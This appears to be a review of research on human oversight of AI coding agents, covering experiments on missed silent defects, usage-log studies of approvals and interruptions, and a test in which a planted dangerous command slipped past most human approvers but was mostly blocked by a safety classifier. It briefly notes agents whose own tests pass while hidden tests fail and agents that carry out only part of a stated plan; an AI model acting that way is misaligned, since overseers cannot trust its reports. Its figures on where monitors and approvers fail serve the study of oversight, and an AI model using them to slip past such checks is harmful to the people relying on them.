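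People's ability to check the answer themselves also matters. Most adults can solve a grade-school problem without help, so the format of the explanation makes less difference. In the entrance-exam study, when participants said they already knew the answer, they correctly judged 80% of the model's answers with no explanation. When they said they couldn't solve the problem, they correctly judged 47% with no explanation and 59% with a trace. These subgroups are small, and participants sorted themselves into them.

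In both experiments, as in the Magentic-UI studies, people's opinion of an explanation was a poor guide to whether it improved their judgement. Participants in one experiment rated one-sided arguments the most helpful, and those in the other rated structured steps more useful, but neither group caught more errors with the format it preferred. *AI Knows Best?* (2025), which tested explanations on tutoring decisions, found that written reasoning made people accept more of the AI's good suggestions but also more of its bad ones.

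*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) offers an explanation that fits many of these results. A hint from an AI system improves people's judgement when it makes the right answer easy to verify, for instance by pointing to one passage in a long text. It fails when verifying takes more effort than people are willing to make. Each step in Schröppel's structured solutions may have been easier to check, but the solutions were about three times as long as the ordinary ones because every step had to repeat its own context.

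## Finding hidden defects in a coding agent's work

Code is easier to check than most of what agents produce, because anyone who doubts a program can run it on a case they choose. Programming teams also usually require new code to pass automatic tests before they merge it into the main program. But passing is evidence only about the cases the tests cover, and a silent defect lies outside them. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave people a coding agent that sometimes left such defects in its work, and recorded how they checked it.

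### Six short Python tasks

Thirty-six people who knew at least basic Python each used the agent to write six short functions. They could see the requirements and the code, run the code on their own inputs in a panel, question the agent, and edit the code by hand. Before they could move on, their code had to pass a set of hidden "pre-merge" checks. The instructions included a warning that these checks covered only basic functionality.

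The researchers controlled the agent's first version of each function. It was correct in two tasks. In two others it had a silent defect but passed the checks, and in the other two it had a blatant defect and failed them, with a comment pointing out the problem. Participants did the tasks in two rounds of three, with each condition appearing once per round, so each person served as their own comparison (a within-subject design). The order of the conditions and the task sets varied between participants.

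One task called for a function that works out each member's total from approved charges, refunds and cancelled charges. The version with the silent defect ignored refunds, as if they were cancellations. The amounts below are invented, but they show which tests would reveal the problem:

| Test for one member | Correct total | Total from the defective code |
|---|---|---|
| Approved charge of $50 | $50 | $50 |
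| Approved charge of $50, cancelled charge of $30 | $50 | $50 |
| Approved charge of $50, refund of $50 | $0 | $50 |

The second test seems thorough because it covers a special case in the requirements, but the code passes it. Only the test with a refund exposes the defect. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its own code, might not expose it. A person could also find the defect by reading the code.

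Real agents leave silent defects too. In *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents build features in stages, the agents' own tests passed at the end of 73.8% of stages. Only 52.7% of those stages passed the benchmark's hidden tests, barely more than the 50.4% of all stages that did. Yet *Human Oversight of Agentic Systems in Practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026), an interview study of 17 developers, reports that some use test results as a guarantee that code is correct.

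### What people believed, did and achieved

Dissanayake and colleagues measure oversight in three ways:

| Dimension | Meaning | Measure |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived oversight | How carefully and successfully people think they evaluated the agent's work | Ratings of confidence and thoroughness, each from 1 to 5 |
| Behavioural oversight | What they visibly did to find or weigh evidence | Inspecting code, reopening the requirements, running tests, questioning the agent |
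| Effective oversight | Whether they found and fixed the planted defect | Resolved or unresolved |

Participants resolved 28 of 71 silent defects (39%), and one more task had no usable outcome. Six participants resolved both of their defects and 14 resolved neither. Average confidence that the code met every requirement was about 4.25 for resolved defects and 4.05 for unresolved ones. Participants rated their confidence at 4 or 5 in 34 of the 43 failures, so a manager who rechecked only the code that people felt unsure about would miss most of the defective code.

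Participants dealt with the visible failures much more readily, but this is weak evidence of good judgement because the software wouldn't let them continue until the checks passed.

Dissanayake and colleagues also don't report how often people damaged a correct function or looked for a fault that wasn't there, so the 39% effective oversight rate has no matching false-alarm rate. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for a related task. In that experiment, 86 Python programmers judged assertions, which are short statements of what must be true of a program's output. They caught 49% of the incorrect assertions and wrongly rejected 26% of the correct ones, which gives a d′ of about 0.6. They were about as confident when they were wrong as when they were right.

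In the *Looks Fine to Me* experiment, self-described beginners resolved 17% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, and the correlation between skill and resolution rate was modest (0.34, p = 0.041). Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Kaufman and colleagues found no relationship between accuracy and programming experience, but their participants only had to judge a line or two of code. Inventing a test and repairing a function probably take more skill.

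The task mattered even more:

| Task | Silent defect | Resolved | Average confidence | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Class times | Merges two classes when one starts exactly as the other ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 minutes |
| Attendance | Drops members from later classes once they have attended one | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 minutes |
| Equipment status | Keeps the first reading listed instead of the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 minutes |
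| Waiting list | Keeps the first request listed instead of the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 minutes |
| Tags | Ends up treating "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 minutes |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 minutes |

The word "refund" in the requirements practically suggests the test that exposes the billing defect. Someone checking the class times has to think of testing two classes where one starts exactly when the other ends, because the more obvious tests, with a clear overlap or a clear gap, both pass. This difference may explain some of the spread, though only a dozen people did each task, and nobody did every task with its silent defect. The overall 39% depends heavily on which six defects the researchers chose, and it might have been 10% if all six had been like the one in the class times.

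### Where checking broke down

Dissanayake and colleagues went through the logs of all 71 cases, including the messages people sent to the agent and the tests they wrote, to see how far each person got.

| How far the person got | Cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Made general checks, such as rerunning the supplied example | 23 |
| Examined a risk specific to the task, but an unrelated one | 5 |
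| Produced evidence of the defect but didn't recognise it | 5 |
| Recognised the defect but didn't resolve it | 4 |
| Resolved it through a check specific to the task | 26 |
| Resolved it some other way | 2 |

Nearly everyone did something beyond the required checks, so a log that recorded only whether people had checked would make their oversight look excellent. People had most trouble deciding what to test. In about four-fifths of the failures, the person never produced a result that could have shown the defect. Once such a result was on the screen, people recognised the problem in 30 of 35 cases and fixed it in 26 of those 30.

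Some participants left that decision to the agent. One said, "I mostly copied the instructions and asked it to handle edge cases." Another participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed upper and lower case, tried mixed-case input, and saw the code fail. An agent can write useful tests, but the person still needs to know which requirements those tests don't cover.

Work by Kaufman and colleagues suggests that programmers often suspect a defect before they find a test that reveals it. The researchers asked ten more programmers to think aloud while judging assertions. In 18 of the 29 cases where a programmer thought an assertion was wrong, the programmer worked through an example that would break it. In 14 of those 18, the example confirmed a doubt the programmer already had. If people check code the same way, those who see nothing odd in it may never write the test that would expose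 its defect.

The middle rows of the table depend on judgement. One researcher coded all the messages and tests, a second independently coded 24% of them, and the two agreed 75% of the time before discussing their differences. The logs also don't show what participants were thinking, so someone who read the code closely, considered refunds and wrongly decided the code handled them could look like someone who had only run the supplied example.

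### Signals of a successful check

If observable behaviour could show whether someone had checked properly, software could prompt people who hadn't. The study collected many candidate signals, using smart glasses to track gaze, a watch to measure heart activity and breathing, and logs of every keystroke and cursor movement.

| Signal on silent-defect tasks | Resolved | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| Time on task | 10.8 minutes | 5.8 minutes |
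| Share of time without typing | 62% | 43% |
| Self-rated thoroughness (1–5) | 4.14 | 3.49 |
| Eye fixations per minute | 147 | 167 |

The difference in time is large, but time on task includes repairing a defect after finding it. People had to work out a fix or ask the agent for one, then run the code again. Part of the extra five minutes is therefore probably a result of finding the defect, but the published averages don't separate the time before people found it from the time after. Someone could separate them by using the logs to measure how long each person took to recognise the defect.

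The programmers in the study by Kaufman and colleagues had nothing to repair, but they still took 27% longer on average when they caught an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than when they missed one (97 seconds). In *Looks Fine to Me*, resolved tasks took 86% longer. The tasks are too different to subtract one percentage from the other, but checking well does seem to take extra time, though less than the 86% suggests.

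A fixed time limit would still be a bad test of oversight. People spent the least time on billing, where they did best, and over two minutes longer on the class times, where all but one failed. Time is more informative for comparing people working on the same task.

The pauses in typing fit the idea that people catch defects by reading and thinking. The researchers examined 21 keyboard and cursor measures, so a few could have differed by chance, but the difference in pauses was strong enough (p < 0.001) to remain significant after correcting for the number of measures. Typing speed and cursor distance didn't distinguish success from failure. The pauses could also include time spent waiting for the agent to make a repair. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar pattern among students using a code-completion tool. Students who spent longer on suggestions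 did better on questions testing their attention, and those who accepted more suggestions with the tab key did worse.

Thoroughness ratings were useful only when compared with the same person's other ratings. When people rated their thoroughness higher than they usually did, they had generally spent longer and run more tests of their own. But people who usually gave high ratings were not detectably more thorough than people who usually gave low ones. Sixteen participants resolved one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their thoroughness 0.93 points higher for the one they resolved. However, they gave the ratings after finishing, so finding a bug may have made them feel more thorough.

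The eye-tracking results show why it matters to compare tasks done by the same person. Across all tasks, eye fixations per minute were lower when the defect was resolved, presumably because some people move their eyes more than others. But the 16 people with one success and one failure made about seven more fixations per minute on the task they got right. After adjustment for time on task, round and task position, the link between fixations and success was too uncertain to rely on.

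The heart and breathing measures didn't reliably distinguish resolved from unresolved defects, or even correct code from failing code. Arousal declined over the session as people settled in. The signal from the glasses' pulse sensor was too noisy to use.

Other studies give similar reasons for caution about bodily signals. In *Using Biometrics to Understand AI-Assisted Coding Performance and its Perception*, Burelli, Calefato and colleagues (2026) found that students' skin conductance correlated with their performance when they programmed without AI, but not when they had AI help. A sensor calibrated on programming without AI could therefore mislead researchers about how well someone is supervising an agent.

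Objective measures can still detect effort that people don't notice. In *Feeling Easier, Working Harder*, White, Rose and colleagues (2026) had 20 students read Java code. Every few seconds, a small motor buzzed against the student's arm or shoulder, and the student pressed a button in response. Slower responses indicate a heavier mental load. Responses were 11.2% slower when an AI assistant was available, but students' ratings of their workload didn't change. Their understanding of the code was high with or without the assistant, so the extra effort doesn't show that they checked the code better.

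### Vigilance after a visible failure

Before the experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of AI. One recalled that an assistant had cited an article that didn't exist, which "snapped me out of it" and led them to check more. The experiment let the researchers test whether a visible failure has this effect, and how long it lasts.

People resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the defect came in the task right after a visible failure, and 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between. Dissanayake and colleagues suggest that the failure put people on guard and that one success was enough to relax them again.

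The 11 cases came from only six people and the 24 from 12. A test that treated each participant as one unit, which is appropriate for repeated measurements, gave p = 0.046, which is only just significant. The two groups also had only the equipment and waiting-list tasks in common. The difference remained after adjusting for each task's difficulty (p = 0.020), but the difficulty estimates are rough because each task had only about a dozen attempts.

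With one more success in the smaller group, the difference between tasks would not have been statistically significant, and the published figures suggest that one may be missing. The reported success rate for all silent defects that followed a visible failure is 40% of 35 cases, which is 14 successes, but the counts for the two groups, 12 and 1, add up to 13. If the missing success belongs to the smaller group, its score becomes 2 of 11, and Fisher's exact test of the difference between tasks gives a p-value of about 0.14.

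The results for silent defects that came before the visible failure also fit the theory poorly. People resolved 39% of those. If a failure raises vigilance only temporarily, performance should later return to roughly that level, but it fell to 9%. Bad luck, tiredness or harder tasks could explain such a low figure, since the silent defect in this group always came last in its round. The 50% resolved immediately after a failure is only modestly above 39%. The 39% is also not a clean baseline, because by the second round everyone had already met a visible failure in the first.

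Other evidence also makes the idea plausible. In *How Can I Trust You?*, Ebinger, Neuhuber and Kubicek (2025) put 40 people in a simulated self-driving car, where they could watch videos on a tablet. In one drive, the car twice swerved hard into the next lane. Among the 20 people for whom this happened early, attention to the road rose at once, but by the end of the drive it was no higher than at the start. Their trust also recovered, but more slowly. The study shows that the extra attention soon fades, but it doesn't test whether people can find a subtle defect when they do look, because a swerving car is obvious to anyone who looks up.

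### Why the second round went better

Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions. The share of silent defects they resolved then rose from 28% (10 of 36) to 51% (18 of 35).

| Stage reached | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
| Checked beyond the required checks | 92% | 91% |
| Examined a risk specific to the task | 50% | 63% |
| Produced evidence of the defect | 42% | 57% |
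| Recognised the defect | 31% | 54% |
| Resolved it (including by other routes) | 28% | 51% |

People checked just as often as before, but they were more likely to recognise and resolve defects. These improvements were statistically significant after adjustment for the task, while those in the two stages before recognition were not. In the first round, four of the 15 people who had produced evidence of a defect failed to recognise it, compared with one of 20 in the second.

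Practice could explain some of this. By the fourth task, participants knew the interface and had seen how the agent worked and what kind of requirements to expect. That should help them design better tests and spend less attention on navigating the interface.

Feedback is another candidate, and there is good evidence that it matters. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026) had people discuss reasoning questions with an AI assistant that was always right, always wrong, or right half the time. When participants saw the correct answer after each conversation, they came to follow the reliable assistant 67% of the time and the unreliable one 21%. Without feedback, they followed them 38% and 48% of the time, so they did not learn from experience alone which assistant to trust.

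Distrust was enough to protect people in those experiments because each question had only two possible answers, but a programmer who distrusts an agent's code still has to find the line that is wrong. The feedback in *Looks Fine to Me* barely lowered average confidence on silent-defect tasks, from 4.17 to 4.09. It seems to have changed how people checked more than how sure they felt afterwards.

Participants could also learn from their results that the researchers hid defects in code that passed its checks. One who had felt sure of all three tasks but failed one said this suggested "there might be a trap in the questions", and checked more thoroughly in the second round. Such suspicion could easily account for the better recognition of evidence, because someone who expects a trap is less likely to dismiss an odd result as intended behaviour. The conditions also came in the same order in both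 rounds, so an observant participant might have guessed which task to suspect.

Earlier experiments on code review show how much such knowledge can help. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (2021) reports that 80 of 146 developers missed a planted security flaw. After the researchers told those 80 that the code contained one, 20 found it. If awareness helped the same proportion of people who would otherwise have missed a silent defect, it would raise the success rate from 28% to about 46%, most of the way to 51%. The code and flaws differed between the studies, so this shows only that awareness could explain much of the difference.

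Telling reviewers what kind of problem to look for can help more. In *Less is More*, Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues (2022) planted two security flaws in some code and asked 150 developers to review it. Of those given no special instructions, 3% found one flaw and 21% found the other. Of those asked to focus on security, 46% found the first and 61% found the second. Adding a checklist brought no significant further gain, even when it contained only items relevant to that code.

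Which explanation is right matters for ordinary work, because a team could give its developers practice and show them the defects they had missed. It couldn't easily make them as suspicious as someone who knows that an experimenter has hidden a fault, particularly since defects are usually much rarer at work than in a study where four of six tasks begin with one. Having one group do both rounds without seeing any results would show how much practice contributes. Telling another group at the outset that some code would pass the checks and still be wrong would show how much of the improvement comes from awareness alone.

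## What usage logs and field interviews show about oversight

People in an experiment know they are being studied, and some begin to suspect that errors have been planted. Usage logs record what people do with a working product when nobody has planted errors, and they cover far more people than a laboratory study can. But the logs don't show which outputs were wrong, so nobody knows how many errors there were to catch.

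Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) draws on millions of interactions with agents that run on Claude, the company's language model. Some come from Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding agent, where the researchers can follow a whole session and see when Claude worked, when it asked a question and when the user stopped it. But Claude Code is only one product, used overwhelmingly for programming, where results are unusually easy to test.

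The other interactions come from the company's public API, through which other firms' software calls Claude. It covers thousands of customers in many industries, but the researchers had no reliable way to group its requests into sessions, so they analysed single tool calls, such as an agent running a command or sending an email. They could see the conversation that led up to a call, but not whether one of the customer's employees checked the result an hour later in another program.

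### Five measures and what they count

| Measure | Counted over | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Turn duration: the time from when Claude starts work until it finishes, asks a question or the user interrupts | Turns in Claude Code | Median about 45 seconds; 99.9th percentile up from under 25 minutes to over 45 |
| Full auto-approval: Claude acts without asking permission for each action | Sessions in Claude Code | About 20% for users with under 50 sessions, over 40% by 750 sessions |
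| Interruptions: the user stops Claude while it is working | Turns in Claude Code | 5% for users with around 10 sessions, about 9% for experienced users |
| Interventions by people | Sessions of the company's own staff | Average of 5.4 in August 2025, 3.3 in December |
| Human involvement: a person appears to take part in some way | Tool calls on the public API | 73% overall; 87% on the simplest tasks, 67% on complex ones |

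Interruptions per turn rose with experience, while interventions per session fell over time among the staff. These figures describe different people, but both trends could hold for the same person, because

$$\text{interventions per session} = \text{turns per session} \times \text{interventions per turn}$$

With hypothetical session lengths of 60 and 30 turns, intervening in 9% of turns in the longer session gives 5.4 interventions, and intervening in 11% in the shorter one gives 3.3. The person intervenes in a larger share of turns in the shorter session, but fewer times overall.

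The most encouraging result in the study is that staff intervened less and apparently got better work, as Claude's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. But Claude judged success from the transcripts, so it would probably have counted a task as a success if the work had a defect that nobody noticed.

Turn durations, auto-approvals and interruptions come fairly directly from the logs, but the researchers had Claude judge from the records how hard a task was, whether a person was involved, and why users interrupted. They compared its judgements with internal data where they could, but privacy rules kept them from reading customers' records. When Claude found no human involvement it was nearly always right, but it sometimes reported involvement where there was none, for instance when an agent was moderating somebody's message. Anthropic therefore treats the involvement figures as upper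 bounds, though they cover only involvement that shows up around the tool call, and a customer may also review the work later.

Counting tool calls also gives busy agents more weight. Suppose nine customers each run one supervised agent that makes ten calls, and a tenth customer runs one unsupervised agent that makes 210. People supervise 90% of these agents but only 30% of the calls.

Turn duration is the weakest of the five indicators of oversight. A 45-minute turn looks the same whether the user watched it or was away, and a faster model shortens turns even if no one supervises it more closely.

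### Why approvals and interruptions both rise

Anthropic attributes the two trends in Claude Code to a change in how users supervise it as they gain experience. New users approve each action before Claude takes it, so they seldom need to interrupt. Experienced users let it run, monitor it and step in when something goes wrong. Anthropic concludes that requiring a person to approve every action would add friction without necessarily making anyone safer. The company has an interest in that conclusion because it sells the agent, but the argument should still be judged on its merits.

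The explanation fits the data, but so do others. For example, heavy users may differ from occasional ones. The curves cover people who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study came out on 18 February 2026, so anyone who reached 750 sessions averaged about five a day. The curves compare these people with everyone who has tried the product a few times, many of whom will never use it that heavily. If heavy users were more willing to auto-approve from the start, auto-approval would rise along the curve even if nobody changed their habits. Following the same people over time would settle whether their habits changed.

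The product's defaults also affect who counts as cautious. Claude Code asks for permission unless the user changes the setting, so someone who wanted auto-approval from the start counts as cautious until they turn it on.

Anthropic acknowledges that experienced users may also attempt harder tasks, and users interrupt more on complex tasks, whoever they are. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions, shows that the kind of work changed between October 2025 and April 2026. The share of sessions spent fixing broken code fell from 33% to 19%, and the estimated value of an average session, based on freelance prices, rose by 27%. Because the study tracks these changes by date rather than by user experience, they make it plausible that experienced users attempt harder tasks but don't confirm it.

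Longer turns could produce the same pattern, because a turn with more actions offers more chances to interrupt. The later study found that a prompt set off about 12 actions when Claude rated the user an expert at the task, and five when it rated the user a novice. If experienced users' turns contained 80% more actions than new users' turns, both groups would have the same interruption rate per action, despite the rise from 5% to 9%. Expertise at a task isn't the same as time spent with Claude Code, so we can't assume that experienced users' turns were that much longer, but interruptions per action would be a better measure of vigilance.

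### What people interrupt for

It is tempting to count each interruption as a caught error. Anthropic had Claude sort 500,000 interruptions by reason, and the most common reasons were these:

| Why the user interrupted | Share |
|---|---|
| To provide missing technical context or corrections | 32% |
| Claude was slow, hanging or doing too much | 17% |
| The user had enough help to carry on alone | 7% |
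| The user wanted to take the next step, such as testing | 7% |
| To change the requirements | 5% |

The list leaves about a third of interruptions unexplained. Only the first listed reason clearly includes correcting an error, and it combines corrections with information the user had forgotten to supply. If the same shares hold for experienced users, they interrupt to add context or a correction in just under 3% of turns.

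Users may make most of their corrections after Claude has stopped, and a count of interruptions would leave these out. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar et al., 2026) covers almost 18,000 sessions from developers who let a logging tool publish their work with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 3.5% to 5.2% of turns, depending on how much of the code it wrote. But after about 46% of prompts, they used their next message to correct the agent, reject its work or report that something was broken.

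A language model labelled the pushback, and the developers were early adopters of a tool that records only sessions that lead to a commit (a saved change to the program). The exact figure may not carry over to other users, but the gap is so large that pushback is probably more common than interruption among ordinary users too.

When users interrupted, they often did so just as Claude finished its plan and was about to start work. The action that ends planning made up 0.1% of all agent tool calls but 14.7% of the last calls before an interruption. These users were apparently reviewing the plan, which is useful oversight but different from watching a run and spotting a mistake.

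The two log studies also differ on how often Claude asks for help. Anthropic found that Claude stopped to ask for clarification more often than users interrupted it, and more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. It counts these stops as a form of oversight because the agent hands a decision back to a person. Baumann and colleagues found such stops in only about 3% of turns, making them less common than user interruptions. The studies had different users and may also have counted questions differently.

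### Whether anyone is watching

A user who never looks at an auto-approved run leaves the same log as one who watches closely and sees nothing wrong. Interruption rates, like acceptance rates, don't show how well users detect errors. If users never interrupt a good turn, a 9% interruption rate could mean that the agent goes wrong in 10% of turns and users stop nine in ten of those, or that it goes wrong in 30% and they stop only three in ten.

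Better evidence of declining attention comes from code review. When an agent proposes a change to a shared program, someone usually has to approve it first. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten such proposals on the code-sharing site GitHub. The approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of their reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments on the code fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of their reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Unlike the Claude Code curves, these figures compare each reviewer's earlier and later behaviour, so a change of users can't explain the difference.

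Yu and colleagues think habit is the most likely cause, with reviewers approving by reflex as their workload grows. They point out that approvals of human-written code fell over the same months. But improvements in the agents would also explain why approvals rose only for agent-written code, and the agents' makers did update them during the study. Better code also needs fewer comments. The researchers did not directly measure code quality, and they concede that the higher approval rate would be rational if the code had improved.

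Their follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (Yu, Liu and Zhang, 2026), weakens the case for habit a little more. It examined 10,104 comments by the same reviewers. If people were reading less carefully, their comments might become vaguer or more repetitive, but the variety of vocabulary, the references to specific code and the share of comments asking for a change or an answer showed no steady decline. However, a reviewer who approves without reading may leave no comment, and an analysis of comments would miss those approvals.

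Acceptance figures in *SWE-chat* are just as ambiguous. Developers kept 65% of the code an agent wrote when it wrote nearly everything, and 56% when they shared the writing. Baumann and colleagues say the higher rate could mean that the code was better or that people scrutinised it less. They also ran an automatic security scanner, which found 0.47 new vulnerabilities per 1,000 lines when the agent wrote nearly everything, 0.15 when the writing was shared, and 0.12 when people wrote alone. Users pushed back about equally often in all three cases, so frequent pushback evidently doesn't guarantee catching this kind of defect. The projects may have differed in other ways, but the scanner measures how many defects got through, which the interruption logs don't.

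### How developers describe their oversight

Much of the work of oversight happens outside the moments that logs count. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, the researchers asked their 17 developers in July and August 2025 what they did before, during and after an agent's run. They found four kinds of work:

| Kind of oversight | What developers do | What a count of interruptions shows |
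|---|---|---|
| Control in advance | Write standing instructions, forbid certain actions, limit what the agent may do alone | Nothing |
| Planning together | Draft a plan with the agent, split it into small tasks, supply a piece of the code | Only a plan that the user cuts short |
| Monitoring during the run | Watch the actions, pause or stop the agent | Only the times the user steps in |
| Review afterwards | Read the changes, run tests, ask for fixes | Nothing |

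The developers talked most about reviewing an agent's work after a run and rarely monitored agents during one. Most never actively followed an agent's reasoning, and those who looked at it mostly skimmed. This fits poorly with the idea that experienced users watch and step in. When they noticed trouble during a run, they often did so through indirect signs, such as the agent taking unusually long. This resembles the second most common reason for interrupting Claude. Some found it hard to redirect an agent during a task, and one preferred to stop it, rewrite the prompt and start again.

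The conflict may be smaller than it looks. These developers gave agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. Twelve of the 17 worked at the same company as the researchers, and all the interviews were done before the Claude Code users in the interruption data had signed up. People with longer runs may well monitor more. But in *From Watching to Steering*, users went to a redesigned trace with particular questions, and they didn't follow the whole run either. In a survey of 21 experienced users for *Hedwig* (2026), which adjusts how often a coding agent checks in, 11 preferred check-ins at key milestones and two wanted them only when something risky or unexpected came up. Yet 13 of the 21 worried about subtle bugs that pass review.

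The interviewed developers also reviewed code more or less closely depending on what it was for. One read and approved every line that would join a larger system. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes, where a mistake would matter little. A session that looks careless may therefore be sensible, and evaluators can't tell whether it was from a log that doesn't record the stakes.

The developers used rules of thumb to get through the review. They treated a good plan as an accurate account of what the agent had done, although an agent can depart from its plan or, as with the currency trades, carry out only part of it. They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, but tests can miss defects. They looked for signs of trouble by skimming file changes, summaries and the agent's stated reasons, even though the agent had written much of that material itself.

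Their fourth rule was to trust the agent on unfamiliar tasks. One developer used an unfamiliar programming library however the model suggested, because he couldn't judge the suggestions. Another gave the same prompt to two agents and felt more confident when they agreed. Agreement is evidence if the agents make different mistakes, but much weaker evidence if both misread an ambiguous request in the same way.

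The researchers see these rules as a necessary response to having more work than anyone can check, not as laziness. That seems fair, but the interviews can't show how many errors the rules let through. All 17 interviewees were also experienced programmers, most of them at well-resourced firms, and people who know less about code would presumably have to trust the agent more often.

### Short runs and human checks in deployed agents

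Organisations that deploy agents can also decide in advance when a person will intervene. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 306 practitioners, analysed the 86 responses about systems in production or pilot use, and interviewed 20 teams. In 68% of the deployed systems, the agent ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and in 47% it ran fewer than five. Many teams fixed the sequence of tasks and left the agent to complete each one.

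Pan and colleagues also report that 74% of respondents relied mainly on human evaluation, with experts, operators or users checking whether the output was correct. Only 31 people answered that question, compared with 60 for the question about steps. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% also used a language model as a judge, so the result is better evidence that human checking was common than that it was each team's main method. The respondents came largely from the researchers' professional networks and from events for people who build agents. All the data are from 2025, and agents probably run for longer now.

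A ten-step limit guarantees a pause, but the person may approve whatever is waiting. Testing whether people do this requires an experiment, such as planting a dangerous command. Some of the interviewed teams came closer to measuring missed errors. A language model scored its confidence in each answer, and experts reviewed the low-confidence answers and a random sample of the high-confidence ones. The random sample lets a team estimate how many errors it would otherwise have accepted, provided the experts recognise them.

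Code is easier to check than work in other settings, where people discover mistakes later. Teams that use AI agents for insurance work, for instance, might learn of a mistake only through a financial loss or a delay in approving a patient's treatment. Logs from coding tools therefore probably show oversight under unusually favourable conditions.

### When checking is worth its cost

Checking less can be reasonable, because checking takes time and the system may deserve some trust. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a repeated game between users and developers of AI systems. The paper defines trust as checking less often, a behaviour closer to what the other studies call reliance.

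In the model, a share α of developers make safe systems and the rest make unsafe ones. A user who adopts a safe system gains b in each round. An unsafe one yields μb, where μ is negative if it does harm. A trusting user always adopts and never checks. A checking user pays ε per round, and gives up an unsafe system after the first round. With r rounds, their average payoffs per round are

$$\text{trusting} = \alpha b + (1-\alpha)\mu b$$

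$$\text{checking} = \alpha b + (1-\alpha)\frac{\mu b}{r} - \varepsilon$$

Subtracting one from the other shows that checking pays when

$$\varepsilon < (1-\alpha)(-\mu)\,b\left(1-\frac{1}{r}\right)$$

Suppose 90% of systems are safe, a safe one gains the user 10 per round, an unsafe one loses 20 (so μ is −2), and the user expects 20 rounds. Checking is then worthwhile if the effort it takes is equivalent to a loss of less than 1.9 per round. If 99% of systems are safe, the limit drops to 0.19. A user who has learned that an agent is reliable can therefore have good reason to approve more and check less, but the log would look the same if the user had stopped paying attention.

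The model also includes users who check every round at first and only occasionally after a run of good results. Users who check the first three rounds and then one in ten make 4.7 checks on average over 20 rounds with a safe system. Bashir and colleagues find that the whole population tends towards one of three outcomes: unsafe systems that nobody adopts, unsafe systems that most people adopt, or safe systems that most people adopt. The good outcome requires that penalties for unsafe systems exceed the extra cost of making them safe, and that checking is easy enough for users to keep doing some of it.

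Applying this to a single agent's work takes care, because the model treats a developer as either always safe or always unsafe during a game. Past results therefore predict later ones well, and even poor checking works. If each check caught an unsafe system only half the time, the user would adopt the system for about two rounds instead of one, and the limit in the first example would fall only from 1.9 to 1.8. But a coding agent can do 20 tasks well and leave a silent defect in the next, and a user who misses that defect may not get a second chance to catch it.

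## Testing human approval with a planted dangerous command

A log of approvals doesn't show whether people read what they approved. A direct test is to show people a request they should refuse and count how many refuse it. Anthropic did this with more than a thousand people, and in August 2026 it used the result to justify asking Claude Code's users for approval less often.

Until then, Claude Code normally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. In auto mode, a classifier model decides which actions to allow and which to block. It is meant to block actions that are irreversible, destructive or aimed outside the user's own environment. After a block, Claude usually finds a safer way to continue or asks the user. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced the change for new sessions on three subscription plans. According to the *Claude Code Complete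 User Handbook* (2026), auto mode is now the default on every plan.

### One request in each session

Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in an environment set up for the study rather than on their own projects. They knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, a clearly dangerous command replaced the text of one permission request, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no damage because only the displayed text had changed.

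The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 commands, or 13.6% (95% interval about 11.5% to 15.7%). The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures follow by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
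| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

A second reviewer is most useful when they notice what the first one overlooks, but the testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that the classifier missed. If every command had needed approval from both a tester and the classifier, together they would have stopped 943, or 89.6%.

Testers also refused the command less often as sessions went on, from about 17% of the time early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Fatigue could explain the drop, but rest alone would not have made the testers good reviewers, since even those who saw the command early missed it about 83% of the time. Each tester saw only one planted command, so the early and late figures come from different people. Anthropic doesn't say whether the timing was random, and refusals may have dropped because people who click through requests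 quickly are more likely to reach 50.

### What a 97% approval rate leaves open

Users of Claude Code approve 97% of permission requests in ordinary work. Anthropic grants that most of these requests are probably safe, but takes the figure as a sign that many users click by reflex. The figure alone can't support this. If q is the share of requests that are dangerous, H the share of those that users refuse, and F the share of harmless requests they refuse, then

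$$\text{approval rate} = (1-q)(1-F) + q(1-H)$$

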